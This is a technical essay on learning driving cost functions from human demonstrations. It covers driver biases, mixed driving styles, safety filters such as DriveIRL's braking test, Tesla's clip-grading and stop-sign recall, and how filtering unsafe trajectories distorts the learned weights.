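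The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, inference became so poor that the learner could have done better by ignoring the demonstrations and keeping its prior. Approximate corrections recovered much of the loss, and in many cases it was enough to know the type of bias but not its strength. An approximate correction would also help with the late driver. An engineer who believed the delay was 0.8 seconds would add 12 m to each recorded gap, leaving an error of 3 m instead of 15 m.

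Chan and colleagues simulated all of these people, so they always knew which bias each one had. They suggest training human demonstrators to act short-sightedly so that they reveal more. Drivers would have to do this in a simulator.

### Estimating beliefs along with preferences

If the bias is unknown, a learner can try to estimate it from the same recordings. In the framework Rawat and Rust describe, choices depend on people's beliefs about what each action will lead to, so late perception counts as a false belief about where the car is. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which the learned reward was more accurate when the learner also estimated the person's beliefs about dynamics. They also cite researchers who tried to learn biases in general from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

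Suppose a driver wants to stop 20 m from the queue but brakes one second late. The delay adds 10 m of travel at 10 m/s and 15 m at 15 m/s, so the car stops 10 m from the queue in the first case and 5 m in the second. If the learner assumes in advance that the preferred gap doesn't depend on speed, it can infer both the delay and the 20 m preference from these two stops, and so correct the bias without being given the delay.

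But a cautious driver might plan a larger margin when approaching faster, say 15 m from 10 m/s and 20 m from 15 m/s. With the same one-second delay, this driver stops 5 m from the queue both times. The joint model then wrongly infers that the driver has no delay and prefers a 5 m margin. The model assumes that preferences don't vary with speed. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and it can't be tested from the recordings. Measuring drivers' reaction times separately would be safer.

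Biases can also fade with practice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study a demonstrator who is still learning the task. In one version, the demonstrator's average shortfall shrinks towards zero over time, and in another, the demonstrator's behaviour converges to the Boltzmann-rational model. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the reward and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases. The approach suits a novice driver whose mistakes disappear with experience better than it suits the late driver, who has stopped safely thousands of times and so has little reason to improve.

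Even a perfect model of the driver's beliefs and mistakes would not single out one reward function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, assume that the learner knows exactly how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. Many rewards still fit the demonstrations, and they lead to different behaviour in new surroundings. Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with the average of a bounded set of these rewards, as a compromise between picking one arbitrarily and preparing for the worst. This is sensible, but if the model of the driver is wrong, the whole set of rewards will be wrong too.

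### Cautious and aggressive drivers in one dataset

A learned cost function can also be wrong when no driver makes a mistake. Suppose half the drivers at a junction always wait for an oncoming car and the other half always go first. Each group may be choosing optimally under its own cost function. A single cost function fitted to both groups assigns equal cost to waiting and going, which describes neither group. A planner that uses it may switch between waiting and going from one planning cycle to the next, because small changes in the scene determine which option has the lower cost.

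The fitting method treats a mixture like this as noise. If half the drivers stop about 35 m behind a queue and the other half about 5 m behind it, with a standard deviation of 3 m in each group, the best single fit is a preferred gap of 20 m with a weight of only 0.002. This fit describes one very careless driver, although the drivers in both groups were careful.

In the master's thesis *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (Delft University of Technology), Koev (2026) objects to filtering out differences in driving style as errors, because many of them are legitimate preferences. One established alternative is to sort the demonstrations into several types and learn a reward for each, but Koev points out that this gives no way to decide which reward the car should use.

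Koev's own method leaves that decision to the designer. It starts from IQ-Learn, an IRL method that learns how good each action is and derives the reward from that. An extra penalty then pulls the reward towards a target

cos α · (own progress) + sin α · (effect on other drivers)

The designer chooses the angle α. An angle of 0° is egoistic, 45° is prosocial and 90° is altruistic.

The main test used a simulated four-way junction without traffic lights. Koev trained an artificial driver for each of the three angles, mixed their demonstrations in equal parts, and trained IQ-Learn on the mixture with and without the extra penalty. Each simulated drive ended in a collision, an arrival or a timeout after 20 seconds.

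| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic demonstrator | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Prosocial demonstrator | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Altruistic demonstrator | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Learned from the mixture | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Mixture, egoistic target | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Mixture, prosocial target | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Mixture, altruistic target | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The driver learned from the plain mixture behaved like none of its three demonstrators, nor like their average. It arrived 24% of the time, while the demonstrators averaged 41%. Its low collision rate is misleading because it stood still about half the time. It had 76 collisions for every 100 arrivals, compared with 41 for the egoistic demonstrator and 46 for the prosocial one. In a simpler grid world, the driver learned from the mixture stopped before the junction and never crossed, even when there was no traffic.

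Choosing a target produced clearly different drivers from the same data. Koev also stresses that the prosocial version collided less often than the prosocial demonstrator (23% against 25%), but that difference is no larger than the variation between runs. The altruistic version's collision rate was 11% because it hardly ever crossed.

The demonstrators are the main weakness of the experiment. An altruistic driver who never arrives and still collides in 29% of drives is unlike any cautious human, so the damage from mixing may be greater here than with real recordings. The cars could choose among only three target speeds, and the measure of effects on others left out pedestrians and cyclists. The target also comes from rewards that Koev wrote by hand, which is part of the work that learning from demonstrations was meant to avoid.

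In the introduction, Koev describes a second danger, in which a mostly safe dataset includes a minority of hostile drives. Koev states that the learned reward then partly absorbs the hostile intent and raises the collision rate. The thesis does not test this, because Koev ran out of time for the planned experiments with contaminated data. The egoistic demonstrator cannot substitute for a hostile one, because it causes collisions by hurrying rather than by trying to disrupt traffic.

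## How an unsafe demonstration is recognised

If a minority of dangerous drives can distort the learned cost, the obvious remedy is to remove them before training. A rule that does this is called a demonstration filter, and it needs a test that a computer or a person can apply to a recording. The usual tests are whether the car hit something, came too close, braked or cornered hard, or broke a traffic rule, and whether the developer trusts the driver. These tests often give different results. For example, someone who follows one second behind a van for an hour, smoothly and within the speed limit, is too close the whole time but may pass every other test.

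### Distances, times and limits

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that the self-driving company Motional tested on the Las Vegas Strip. The researchers scored its simulated driving against numerical limits, which a developer could also apply to recordings of human driving.

| Measure | Definition | Limit |
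|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car hits a vehicle in front of it | None allowed |
| Time to collision | Distance to the other vehicle divided by closing speed | At least 0.95 s |
| Distance | Space to the vehicle ahead | At least 1.5 m |
| Braking | Forward deceleration | Below 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | Cornering or swerving force per unit of mass | Below 4.89 m/s² |
| Forward jerk | Rate of change of forward acceleration | Below 4.13 m/s³ |

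They also label a scenario "close" if the time gap (the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed) is under 1.7 seconds. This label only sorts the data and doesn't count against the driver.

Time gap and time to collision measure different risks. If a car is 10 m behind a van and both are doing 10 m/s, the time gap is one second, but the time to collision is infinite because the distance isn't shrinking. If the van brakes, the time to collision can drop sharply within a second or two, so the time gap gives an earlier warning. Phan-Minh and colleagues mention that in slow traffic, time to collision can stay large even when the bumpers are nearly touching, so they also limit the distance itself.

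The 0.95-second limit is a very loose test of human driving. A car closing on a stationary queue at 10 m/s reaches the limit 9.5 m away, where the driver must immediately brake at 5.3 m/s² or more to avoid a crash. A driver who needs a full second to react would hit the queue before touching the brake. The limit therefore detects emergencies already under way, but not the choices that lead to them.

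The driver who habitually notices hazards one second late would pass every test in the table. That driver brakes at 3 m/s² and stops 5 m behind the queue, and the time to collision never falls below 1.8 seconds. A filter built from these limits would keep the driver's trajectories, so the error would remain in the demonstrations.

Limits also differ between developers. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard in support of European approval for the company's driver-assistance system, records sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² or more as an event. A car that takes a bend of 25 m radius at 36 km/h reaches 4 m/s², which Tesla would record as an event but Motional would accept. The dashboard also counts activations of automatic emergency braking. These indicate danger more directly than hard braking does, but they depend on how the manufacturer has tuned the system.

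Motional's numbers are somewhat circular, because Phan-Minh and colleagues derived the limits from expert driving and then adjusted them according to what worked on the road. Unsurprisingly, the experts' drives in the test set scored a perfect 1.000 for safety and 0.984 for comfort. Limits set this way can show that a planner drives worse than the experts, but they are unlikely to show that the experts follow too closely.

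A filter needs a threshold, whereas a cost function can grade risk continuously. One of Wu and colleagues' features is exp(−d), where d is the smallest distance, in metres, that two cars would reach over the next second at their current speeds. Its value rises smoothly as the cars get closer, from 0.007 at 5 m to 0.37 at 1 m. A filter with a 1.5 m limit would reject a demonstration at 1.4 m but accept one at 1.6 m as readily as one at 20 m.

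### How many crashes 556 hours should contain

Collisions are the least controversial sign of unsafe driving, and nearly useless for filtering. Motional's dataset has 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each, or about 556 hours. At an average of 20 mph, that is about 11,000 miles. At the human rate in Waymo's cities, 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, the recordings should contain

11,000 × 4.06 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.045 crashes

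At the city crash rate, the chance that the dataset contains any reported crash is roughly 4.5%. The lower national rate gives about 2.3%. Counting unreported crashes roughly doubles the city figure to about 9%, so the dataset probably still contains no crash.

Even these estimates are probably too high. The car didn't move in 29% of the scenarios, so to average 20 mph overall it would have had to average 28 mph in the rest, on a congested road with a speed limit of about 34 mph. An average of 10 mph would halve the expected number of reported crashes. The drivers were also trained staff, who presumably crash less often than the public. Congestion could raise the number, since crowded streets may have more minor crashes per mile.

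If the dataset contained a crash, it would probably appear in one or two of the 182,032 scenarios, and removing them would cut about a thousandth of one percent of the training data. At the city rate, a developer would need around 12,000 hours of recordings to expect one reported crash. A collision filter is easy to apply and there is little reason to leave it out, but it leaves the dataset almost unchanged.

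### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

A collision test classifies a drive by its outcome, but a cost function is supposed to explain the driver's choices. Drivers choose under uncertainty, so the same choice can end with or without a crash. If overtaking on a blind bend carries a 1 in 200 chance of hitting an oncoming car, about 50 of 10,000 such manoeuvres will end in a crash. The filter removes those 50 and keeps the other 9,950, although all the drivers made the same decision on the same information.

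Rejecting every drive that contains a collision also rejects some safe driving, such as that of a driver who is hit from behind while waiting at a red light. Counting only frontal collisions, as Phan-Minh and colleagues do, would keep this drive. They use this rule because their simulator replays the recorded movements of the other cars, which don't react, so a planner that stops where the human kept going gets hit by the car behind. Applied to people, the same rule would also excuse a driver who brakes hard for no reason and causes a rear-end collision.

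Close-range measures depend less on luck because they register danger even when nobody crashes. But they also reflect other people's actions. If another car cuts in 10 m ahead at 15 m/s, the driver behind has a time gap of 0.67 seconds that they did not cause. A better test of the driver's care is whether they then ease off or stay that close.

Judging the decision itself means asking what could have happened, given what the driver could see. DriveIRL's safety filter checks each of the planner's candidate trajectories against a scenario in which the car follows the candidate for one second and then brakes, building up gradually to 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start. The candidate passes if the car stays at least 1.5 m from the vehicle ahead throughout.

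At a steady 10 m/s behind a van doing the same speed, the car would travel about 33.5 m before stopping and the van about 14.3 m. The car therefore needs an initial distance of

33.5 − 14.3 + 1.5 ≈ 21 m

or 2.1 seconds. The person following at one second fails at every moment of the drive, whether or not the van ever brakes, which is what a test of decisions should find.

The drawback is that the answer now depends on assumptions about braking. A human driver in an emergency can brake much harder than 2.5 m/s². With 5 m/s² available immediately after the same one-second delay, the car would need only about 7 m, and the one-second follower would pass the test. Motional's gentle figure suits a planner that should keep its passengers comfortable, but as a filter on recorded drives it would reject many that most people would call normal.

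### What a gap threshold throws away

Small gaps between vehicles occur mostly in dense traffic and in the seconds after something has gone wrong. A strict gap threshold intended to filter out habitual tailgating therefore also removes most of the recordings of how people cope with those situations.

In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a filter checks 10,000 recorded drives, each a few seconds long, and discards any in which the time gap to the car ahead falls below 1.5 seconds. In light traffic, only tailgaters fall below that limit. In dense traffic, half the short gaps are due to careless driving and half are forced on the driver by other cars. In emergencies, such as when another car suddenly cuts in, the gap nearly always falls below the limit, and most drivers handle it well.

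| Situation | Recorded | Removed: careless | Removed: well driven | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 9,000 | 180 | 0 | 8,820 |
| Dense traffic | 950 | 285 | 285 | 380 |
| Emergency | 50 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 470 | 325 | 9,205 |

The filter keeps 98% of the drives in light traffic, 40% of those in dense traffic and only 10% of those in emergencies. Overall it discards 8% of the data, and 59% of what it discards was careless. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so anything estimated from emergencies alone becomes about three times as uncertain. Such estimates are probably biased too, because the gap never became small in the five remaining emergencies, which suggests that they were the mildest.

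The learned cost is then based on the least data in the situations where a wrong choice is most dangerous. The data contain thousands of examples of cruising along an empty road and almost none that show how hard to brake when another driver cuts in. Fitting still produces a cost for those situations, but mostly by extrapolating from calm driving.

In Motional's data, 11,232 of the 182,032 scenarios (6.2%) are "close", meaning that the time gap is under 1.7 seconds. A strict safety filter with that threshold would delete all of them as unsafe, even though they would be the most valuable part of the data for a planner meant to drive in heavy traffic. Phan-Minh and colleagues considered such scenarios crucial for learning to follow other cars, and in one experiment they duplicated rare scenarios until the close ones made up 10.0% of the training set. The duplication didn't help their main model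 much, since its training already gave extra weight to examples that it predicted poorly.

DriveIRL also deviated more from the human drive in close scenarios than on average, scoring 3.33 against 2.29 on a measure that combines distance and heading. This is weak evidence that close examples are scarce, because close following may be harder and the average includes the many scenarios in which the car stood still. But it suggests that a planner has too few close examples to discard many of them.

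Filters unrelated to safety can have the same effect. Phan-Minh and colleagues mainly wanted DriveIRL to learn adaptive cruise control, which means adjusting its speed to the car ahead, so they excluded scenarios in which the driver changed lanes or moved far from the lane. This makes sense for that purpose, but it would also exclude a driver who swerved around a fallen ladder. In one of their published road clips, the planner mishandles a sharp cut-in and the safety driver then takes over.

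A filter could avoid some of this loss by keeping demonstrations in which another driver created a small gap and the recorded driver then opened it up again. In the invented example, a perfect version of this rule would keep all 40 of the well-handled emergencies. However, the rule needs accurate tracks of both cars for several seconds, and somebody has to decide how quickly a driver should restore the gap. It would also still discard demonstrations in which the driver had no room to restore it.

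### Collisions that never happened

All of these tests also assume that the recorded positions of the cars are accurate. The NGSIM motorway recordings are a well-known case where some positions are wrong. Coifman and Li (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset*, re-tracked the vehicles in part of the original video and concluded that cleaning up the published positions isn't enough to repair the errors.

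Small position errors can create apparent collisions in the data. If two cars are queuing 2 m apart and each recorded position has a typical random error of 1 m, the measured gap between them has a typical error of 1.4 m. In about 8% of frames the measured gap will be negative, meaning that the cars appear to overlap. A collision filter that discards any drive with one such frame would remove a lot of ordinary queuing.

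Measures of braking are even more sensitive to measurement error, because researchers calculate acceleration from changes in position rather than measuring it directly. With ten positions a second and a random error of only 10 cm in each, the acceleration calculated from three successive positions has a typical error of about 24 m/s², six times Motional's braking limit. Researchers therefore smooth the positions first, but heavy smoothing also flattens real emergency braking, so the choice of smoothing partly determines how many unsafe drives the filter finds.

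At 20 mph and the city crash rate, a nine-second trajectory has about a one in five million chance of containing a reported crash. Cornelisse found apparent collisions in 4.2% of Waymo trajectories, so there are about 200,000 false alarms for every reported crash. Discarding all of these trajectories might still improve the data, but only by removing bad tracking, and most of the discarded trajectories would come from crowded scenes where the cars are close together.

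Keeping the faulty tracks carries a different risk. In *How To Not Drive*, Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) used NGSIM recordings from the US-101 motorway to learn constraints, which are limits on where a car may go, instead of a cost function. Their training labels everything the recorded drivers did as allowed, and labels a planner's own choice as forbidden if it is sufficiently unlike anything in the recordings. If a tracking fault puts one car inside another, the training also labels that position as allowed.

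The learned constraints nevertheless worked fairly well. A planner that used them collided in 0.5% of test cases, left the road in 0.3% and found no permitted trajectory in 1.6%. Tracking faults could have affected these results both in training, by making the constraints permit some overlaps, and in testing, by placing other cars wrongly. The experiment doesn't separate these effects from ordinary planning errors.

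In a real crash, the cars usually change speed abruptly and then stop, or at least leave their lanes. Two cars whose recorded positions overlap for half a second on a motorway and then carry on at 100 km/h almost certainly didn't touch. A filter that checks for these signs before labelling an overlap a collision would avoid many false alarms, although it might miss a light scrape.

### Rules that most drivers break

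A traffic-rule test doesn't depend on luck, because running a red light breaks the rule whether the street is empty or a lorry is coming. But the test needs a map with the signs, lights and speed limits, and it misses dangerous driving that breaks none of the rules on that map.

The bigger difficulty with a strict filter, which keeps only complete stops, is how much it removes. In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD). According to Notebookcheck, Musk said that barely 5% of drivers come to a complete halt at stop signs, and a companion corrected the figure to 0.5%, with no description of how Tesla had measured it. The figure could also mean that 0.5% of drivers stop fully every time, in which case far more than one stop in 200 could be complete. If it describes individual stops, a strict filter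 would keep only 5,000 of every million recorded approaches.

Discarding demonstrations that break the speed limit can bias the data. On a motorway where everyone exceeds the limit when the road is clear, this filter keeps mainly drives slowed by traffic, which show little about how fast people choose to drive with nobody ahead. An engineer could instead keep the speeding recordings and cap the planner's speed so that it obeys the limit.

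Some violations are also good decisions. Crossing a solid line to get around a fallen branch is often better than waiting behind it. A strict rule test discards this drive along with one where the driver crossed the line to overtake, so it has the same weakness in unusual situations as the gap threshold.

### Trusted drivers and graded clips

A developer can avoid most of these measurements by choosing drivers it trusts. Motional trained DriveIRL on recordings of skilled people driving its own car, and Huang and colleagues relied on the labelled car in the Waymo data for similar reasons. Trusting the driver can also cover behaviour that no sensor records, such as whether the driver checks a mirror. But the developer is judging the driver rather than each trajectory, so a good driver's bad moments stay in the data. The method also doesn't work for data from millions of customers whom nobody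 has assessed.

Tesla has described choosing moments of good driving rather than good drivers. Greenspun (2023) quotes an account of this method from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. By early 2023, Tesla's new neural-network planner had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. The engineer Dhaval Shroff denied that this would make the planner only as good as the average driver, "because we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the clips. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Tesla likewise describes the network on its dashboard as imitating "high quality and safe driving from humans".

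A person watching a clip can see that another car cut in and that the driver responded well, but a gap threshold can't detect either. In principle, graders can therefore judge the driver's decision and keep difficult situations that a numerical filter would discard. The weakness is the standard they apply, because Uber passengers give stars for a pleasant and prompt ride, and one who is late for a flight may not mind a rolling stop. Graders may also be swayed by how a clip ends. The passage gives no numerical criteria and no measure of how often two graders agreed, so it is evidence that Tesla filtered its demonstrations but not that the filter worked.

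Other reports suggest that Tesla's standard wasn't strict obedience to traffic law. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* summarises a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former employees who labelled video. The stated aim was for the system to "drive like a human, not a robot that's just following the rules". Seven of the employees described a relaxed attitude to road rules, according to Quartz, which quotes the same investigation. Some workers said they were told to ignore signs banning turns on red or U-turns. These are employees' accounts, and they don't include how many clips of illegal turns were used in training.

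Speeding is a similar case. According to The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026), at least five of nine former labelers told Reuters that they routinely saw FSD exceed the speed limit, and engineers and managers gave the problem low priority. The labelers were describing the software's driving, so their accounts aren't direct evidence of which human drives Tesla selected. But Tesla openly defends some speeding, and in its European application it asks for permission to exceed the detected limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic.

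Most Tesla drivers roll through stop signs, but Musk said that Tesla had trained its system to obey them because regulators insisted. According to InsideEVs, he said during the 2023 drive that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign, because the system had learned from video. Tesla could have trained it to stop by removing rolling stops from the data or by giving extra weight to full stops, which fit Mobileye's category of "rare and correct" behaviour.

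*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, shows that the rolling stops recalled that year were a programmed feature rather than a bad habit learned from human drivers. Tesla introduced the feature in a software update in October 2020, and the recall covered 53,822 cars. A car would roll through a junction at up to 5.6 mph only if the driver had enabled the function, every road into the junction had a stop sign and a limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was sufficient, and the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

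CBS News quotes the regulator as saying that the ban on selling cars with unsafe defects extends to "intentional design choices". Tesla fixed the defect by disabling the function in another update. If the car had learned to roll through stop signs from its drivers, Tesla would have had no list of conditions to inspect and no function to switch off. It would have had to change the training data or add a rule to override the learned behaviour.

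## What removing unsafe trajectories does to the learned cost

A dangerous trajectory can affect a maximum-entropy fit in two places. If someone drove it, its features count towards the average that the fit has to match. If the planner could have generated it, it also belongs to the candidate set, as something other drivers could have done but didn't. A developer removing unsafe trajectories has to decide how to treat them in both places, and some combinations make the learned cost less risk-averse than using no filter.

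A demonstration filter deletes recordings of a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the manoeuvre in the candidate set, while a candidate filter removes it from the set. Any recordings of the manoeuvre then have no matching candidate, so the developer must either delete them too or map them to the most similar candidate that passed the filter.

### A hundred drivers behind a van

Suppose 100 drivers come up behind a slow van. Sixty hang well back (trajectory A), 30 follow at an ordinary distance (B) and ten tailgate (C). Give the three trajectories risks of 1, 2 and 5, and let the cost be w times the risk. The recorded average risk is 1.7, so the fit settles on the w for which

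(exp(−w) + 2 exp(−2w) + 5 exp(−5w)) / (exp(−w) + exp(−2w) + exp(−5w)) = 1.7

The solution is w = 0.466. The table shows how w changes under different filters. The last column is the fitted model's probability of tailgating if all three trajectories are available later.

| Treatment of C in training | Drives counted as A, B, C | Candidates | w | Chance of C later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60, 30, 10 | A, B, C | 0.466 | 8.7% |
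| Recordings deleted | 60, 30, 0 | A, B, C | 0.961 | 1.5% |
| Recordings and candidate deleted | 60, 30, 0 | A, B | 0.693 | 4.0% |
| Recordings projected onto B, candidate deleted | 60, 40, 0 | A, B | 0.405 | 10.6% |
| Recordings projected onto B, candidate kept | 60, 40, 0 | A, B, C | 0.820 | 2.5% |

Deleting only the recordings of tailgating doubles the weight. The data now contain 90 drives in which tailgating was possible and no examples of it, because the filter deleted them all. If the developer also deletes tailgating from the candidates, the fit compares only A with B. Drivers chose A twice as often as B, so w = ln 2 = 0.693.

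Projecting the recordings and deleting C as a candidate gives the lowest weight. The ten tailgaters count as ten more drivers who preferred B to A, so drivers appear to take the riskier of two options 40% of the time, which gives w = ln(60/40) = 0.405. Deleting C also removes the evidence that most drivers could have tailgated and chose not to. Projecting the recordings but keeping C as a candidate raises w to 0.820.

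A planner that always takes the lowest-cost trajectory would hang back with any of these weights, because risk is the only feature. The weight matters when tailgating has some benefit. C has four more units of risk than A, so its cost is 1.86 higher with no filter and 1.62 higher after projection with C deleted. If the time saved by tailgating lowered its cost by 1.7, a planner trained on the unfiltered data would still hang back, but one trained on the filtered data would tailgate.

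The developer can prevent this by running the same filter on the road, so that the planner can't choose C. The penalty on B would still be too low compared with A, but that is a much smaller problem.

The result also depends on which trajectory replaces C. If the most similar safe candidate were A, w would be ln(70/30) = 0.847 and the chance of C would be only 2.3%. But the safe trajectory most similar to a dangerous one usually barely passes the filter, so projection tends to add demonstrations just inside the limit.

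### Which weight is right

The right weight depends on why ten people tailgated. The split between drivers who chose A and those who chose B implies a w of 0.693, at which about four drivers in 100 would tailgate. If the other six were distracted, deleting C from both places gives the right weight. If they were in a hurry and accepted the risk, deleting their trajectories hides a real preference, although a developer may not want the car to copy it.

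The filters are easier to judge when the drivers fit the Boltzmann-rational model exactly. At w = 0.693, 64 of them choose A, 32 choose B and four choose C. Fitting all 100 drives recovers 0.693, and so does deleting C from both the recordings and the model's options. Deleting C only from the recordings still gives 0.961, and projecting the C recordings onto B while deleting C from the options gives 0.575. These last two filters therefore distort the cost even when no driver has made an unusual mistake.

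McFadden explains the difference in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*. He wanted to model how people choose a home without listing every dwelling in a city, and showed that a model with these exponential probabilities gives consistent estimates from a shortened list. The standard fit works if the rule for shortening the list doesn't depend on which of the remaining options the person chose. People whose choice isn't on the list drop out of the sample, as the tailgaters do when the developer deletes C from both places.

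Even with a corrected fit, every option on the list must be a possible recorded choice. Deleting only the recordings breaks this condition, because C stays on the list but can never be the recorded choice. McFadden's result also requires that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Bobu and colleagues found that this fails when some options are near-duplicates.

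In *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) measured the error that arises when a fit assumes people had options they didn't have. They simulated 1,000 people making ten choices each, with a true coefficient of 2. When 30% of the people had only four of the five options that the fit assumed, the estimate was 0.525 too low. The missing options were random, so people would often have liked them, and never choosing them made people seem to care less about what the coefficient measures than they did. A safety filter instead removes recordings of the option that drivers like least, so the estimated weight on risk is too high.

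The size of the overestimate in w depends on the software that generates the candidates. If it produces ten nearly identical ways of tailgating instead of one, deleting only the recordings gives w = 1.36 instead of 0.961. An engineer might welcome the extra caution, but the number of near-duplicates is an arbitrary way to set it.

### Collisions nobody can choose

Some features are nonzero only on unsafe trajectories. Predicted collisions, one of the seven features that Huang and colleagues use, is an example. If a filter deletes every colliding candidate before training, this feature is zero for all the remaining candidates and all the demonstrations. Changing its weight then doesn't change any probabilities, so the recordings can't determine the weight. A penalty on large weights, which Huang and colleagues also use, would set it to exactly zero.

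The resulting cost function would assign no cost to a collision beyond that of other features, such as a small gap. This is harmless as long as the filter catches every colliding trajectory on the road, but if it misses one, the learned cost provides little protection.

Keeping the colliding candidates has the opposite effect. The training data then includes trajectories that collide, but no driver chooses one, so the collision weight grows until the penalty on large weights stops it. Its final size depends more on that penalty than on how people drive, but it is positive, as it should be.

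### Options the driver did and didn't have

These errors all come from a mismatch between the options a learning method assumes and the options the demonstrations really came from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) develops a general theory of such mismatches. Its opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two would conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

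Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch in four small grid worlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of options, and the robot inferred the reward as if the person had picked from another. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2.

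| Which sets contain the best option | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Lacks some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Both | Has extra options | −0.04 |
| Both | Lacks some and has extras | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's | Has extra options | 0.228 |
| Only the robot's | Lacks some and has extras | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mismatches did no harm. The average in the last row is high because of a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These happen when the person picks the least bad of several poor routes, while the robot's set leaves out the worse routes and includes better ones the person didn't have. The person's choice is then the worst in the robot's set, so the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

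Filtering out unsafe candidates could lower the learned penalty on hard braking. Suppose a driver comes round a lorry, finds a stationary queue, and can only brake hard or swerve onto the verge. The driver brakes hard. If the recording starts two seconds earlier, the candidate set also includes gentle braking from the start, which the driver had no reason to choose because the lorry hid the queue. If the filter then removes the swerve as unsafe, hard braking is the harshest option left, and the fit lowers its penalty.

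Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, while the economists found that shortened lists are harmless and extra options are not. These positions don't conflict over tailgating, because almost any driver behind a van could tailgate, so a tailgating trajectory isn't an extra option in the economists' sense. Under both arguments, a developer can therefore keep unsafe candidates in training, provided that the recordings of people choosing them stay in too. Freedman and colleagues used grid worlds far simpler than traffic and drew most of the option sets at random, so their figures don't show how often a filter would cause serious harm on real roads.

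They also point out that one mismatch is easy to detect, because the person does something the robot had assumed was impossible. They recommend the robot then fall back on a safe default. Projection hides this warning by replacing the person's choice with one the robot considers possible. The Volkswagen planner keeps part of the warning by discarding demonstrations whose closest match is too far away.

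### How DriveIRL used its filter

Motional's DriveIRL is the best-documented case of a safety filter in this kind of training. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained it on the 556 hours of expert driving described earlier. Each scenario contains one second of history and ten seconds of future. In a typical scene, the planner generates 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along its route. Each has a constant acceleration, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s², and returns to the middle of the lane if the car has drifted.

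A neural network with about 88,700 parameters then scores the candidates. Its inputs are the time to collision, the distance and speed of the car ahead, the largest jerk, the largest sideways acceleration, the fit with the car's last second of movement, and the speed relative to the limit. The network scores each input and adds the scores using learned weights. The importance of one input can depend on the others, which isn't possible in a simple weighted sum of features.

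The safety filter is the braking test described earlier, which checks whether the car could still stop safely if the vehicle ahead braked hard. In training, Phan-Minh and colleagues removed possibly unsafe candidate trajectories before matching the human's drive to the closest one left. They also describe how the planner can remove unsafe candidates on the road, before the network scores them.

They tested the training step by leaving it out. Each version drove 1,000 simulated scenarios of ten seconds.

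| Demonstration used in training | Safety score | Comfort score | Collided | Came within 1.5 m | Distance from human drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest candidate after filtering | 0.925 | 0.840 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 2.29 |
| Closest candidate, no filter | 0.873 | 0.823 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 2.52 |
| The human's recorded drive | 0.910 | 0.553 | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.87 |

Removing the filter raised collisions from 1 in 1,000 scenarios to 36 in 1,000 (3.6%). That difference is much too large to come from the choice of scenarios, but Phan-Minh and colleagues give only one result per version, so variation between training runs could explain some of it. Of all the changes they tried, only removing the time-to-collision input caused more collisions (5.5%).

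In the last row, Phan-Minh and colleagues used the human's exact trajectory as the demonstration instead of projecting it, and the comfort score fell sharply. They explain that human trajectories differ systematically from generated ones and aren't available on the road. The network can learn to recognise a human trajectory by its shape, which doesn't help it choose among the planner's own.

### Poor driving or poor projection

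The expert drivers in the test set had no collisions and a perfect safety score, so there was apparently little dangerous driving to remove. The filter probably had such a large effect because it mostly corrected bad projections of good driving, though Phan-Minh and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The candidate trajectory closest to a safe human drive can itself be unsafe. Suppose a driver approaches a queue 50 m ahead at 10 m/s, holds that speed for three seconds, then brakes at 3.3 m/s² and stops 5 m short. No candidate with constant acceleration can reproduce this. The one whose position is closest on average decelerates at only about 0.5 m/s² and hits the queue at about 7 m/s after just under six seconds. Without a filter, the network would learn from this colliding trajectory as if an expert had driven it.

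Such bad matches must be rare in undisturbed recordings. When Phan-Minh and colleagues projected experts' six-second drives onto the candidates, the average distance was 0.31 on their combined measure of position and heading. The measured collision rate stayed at zero, and the safety score fell only from 1.000 to 0.984.

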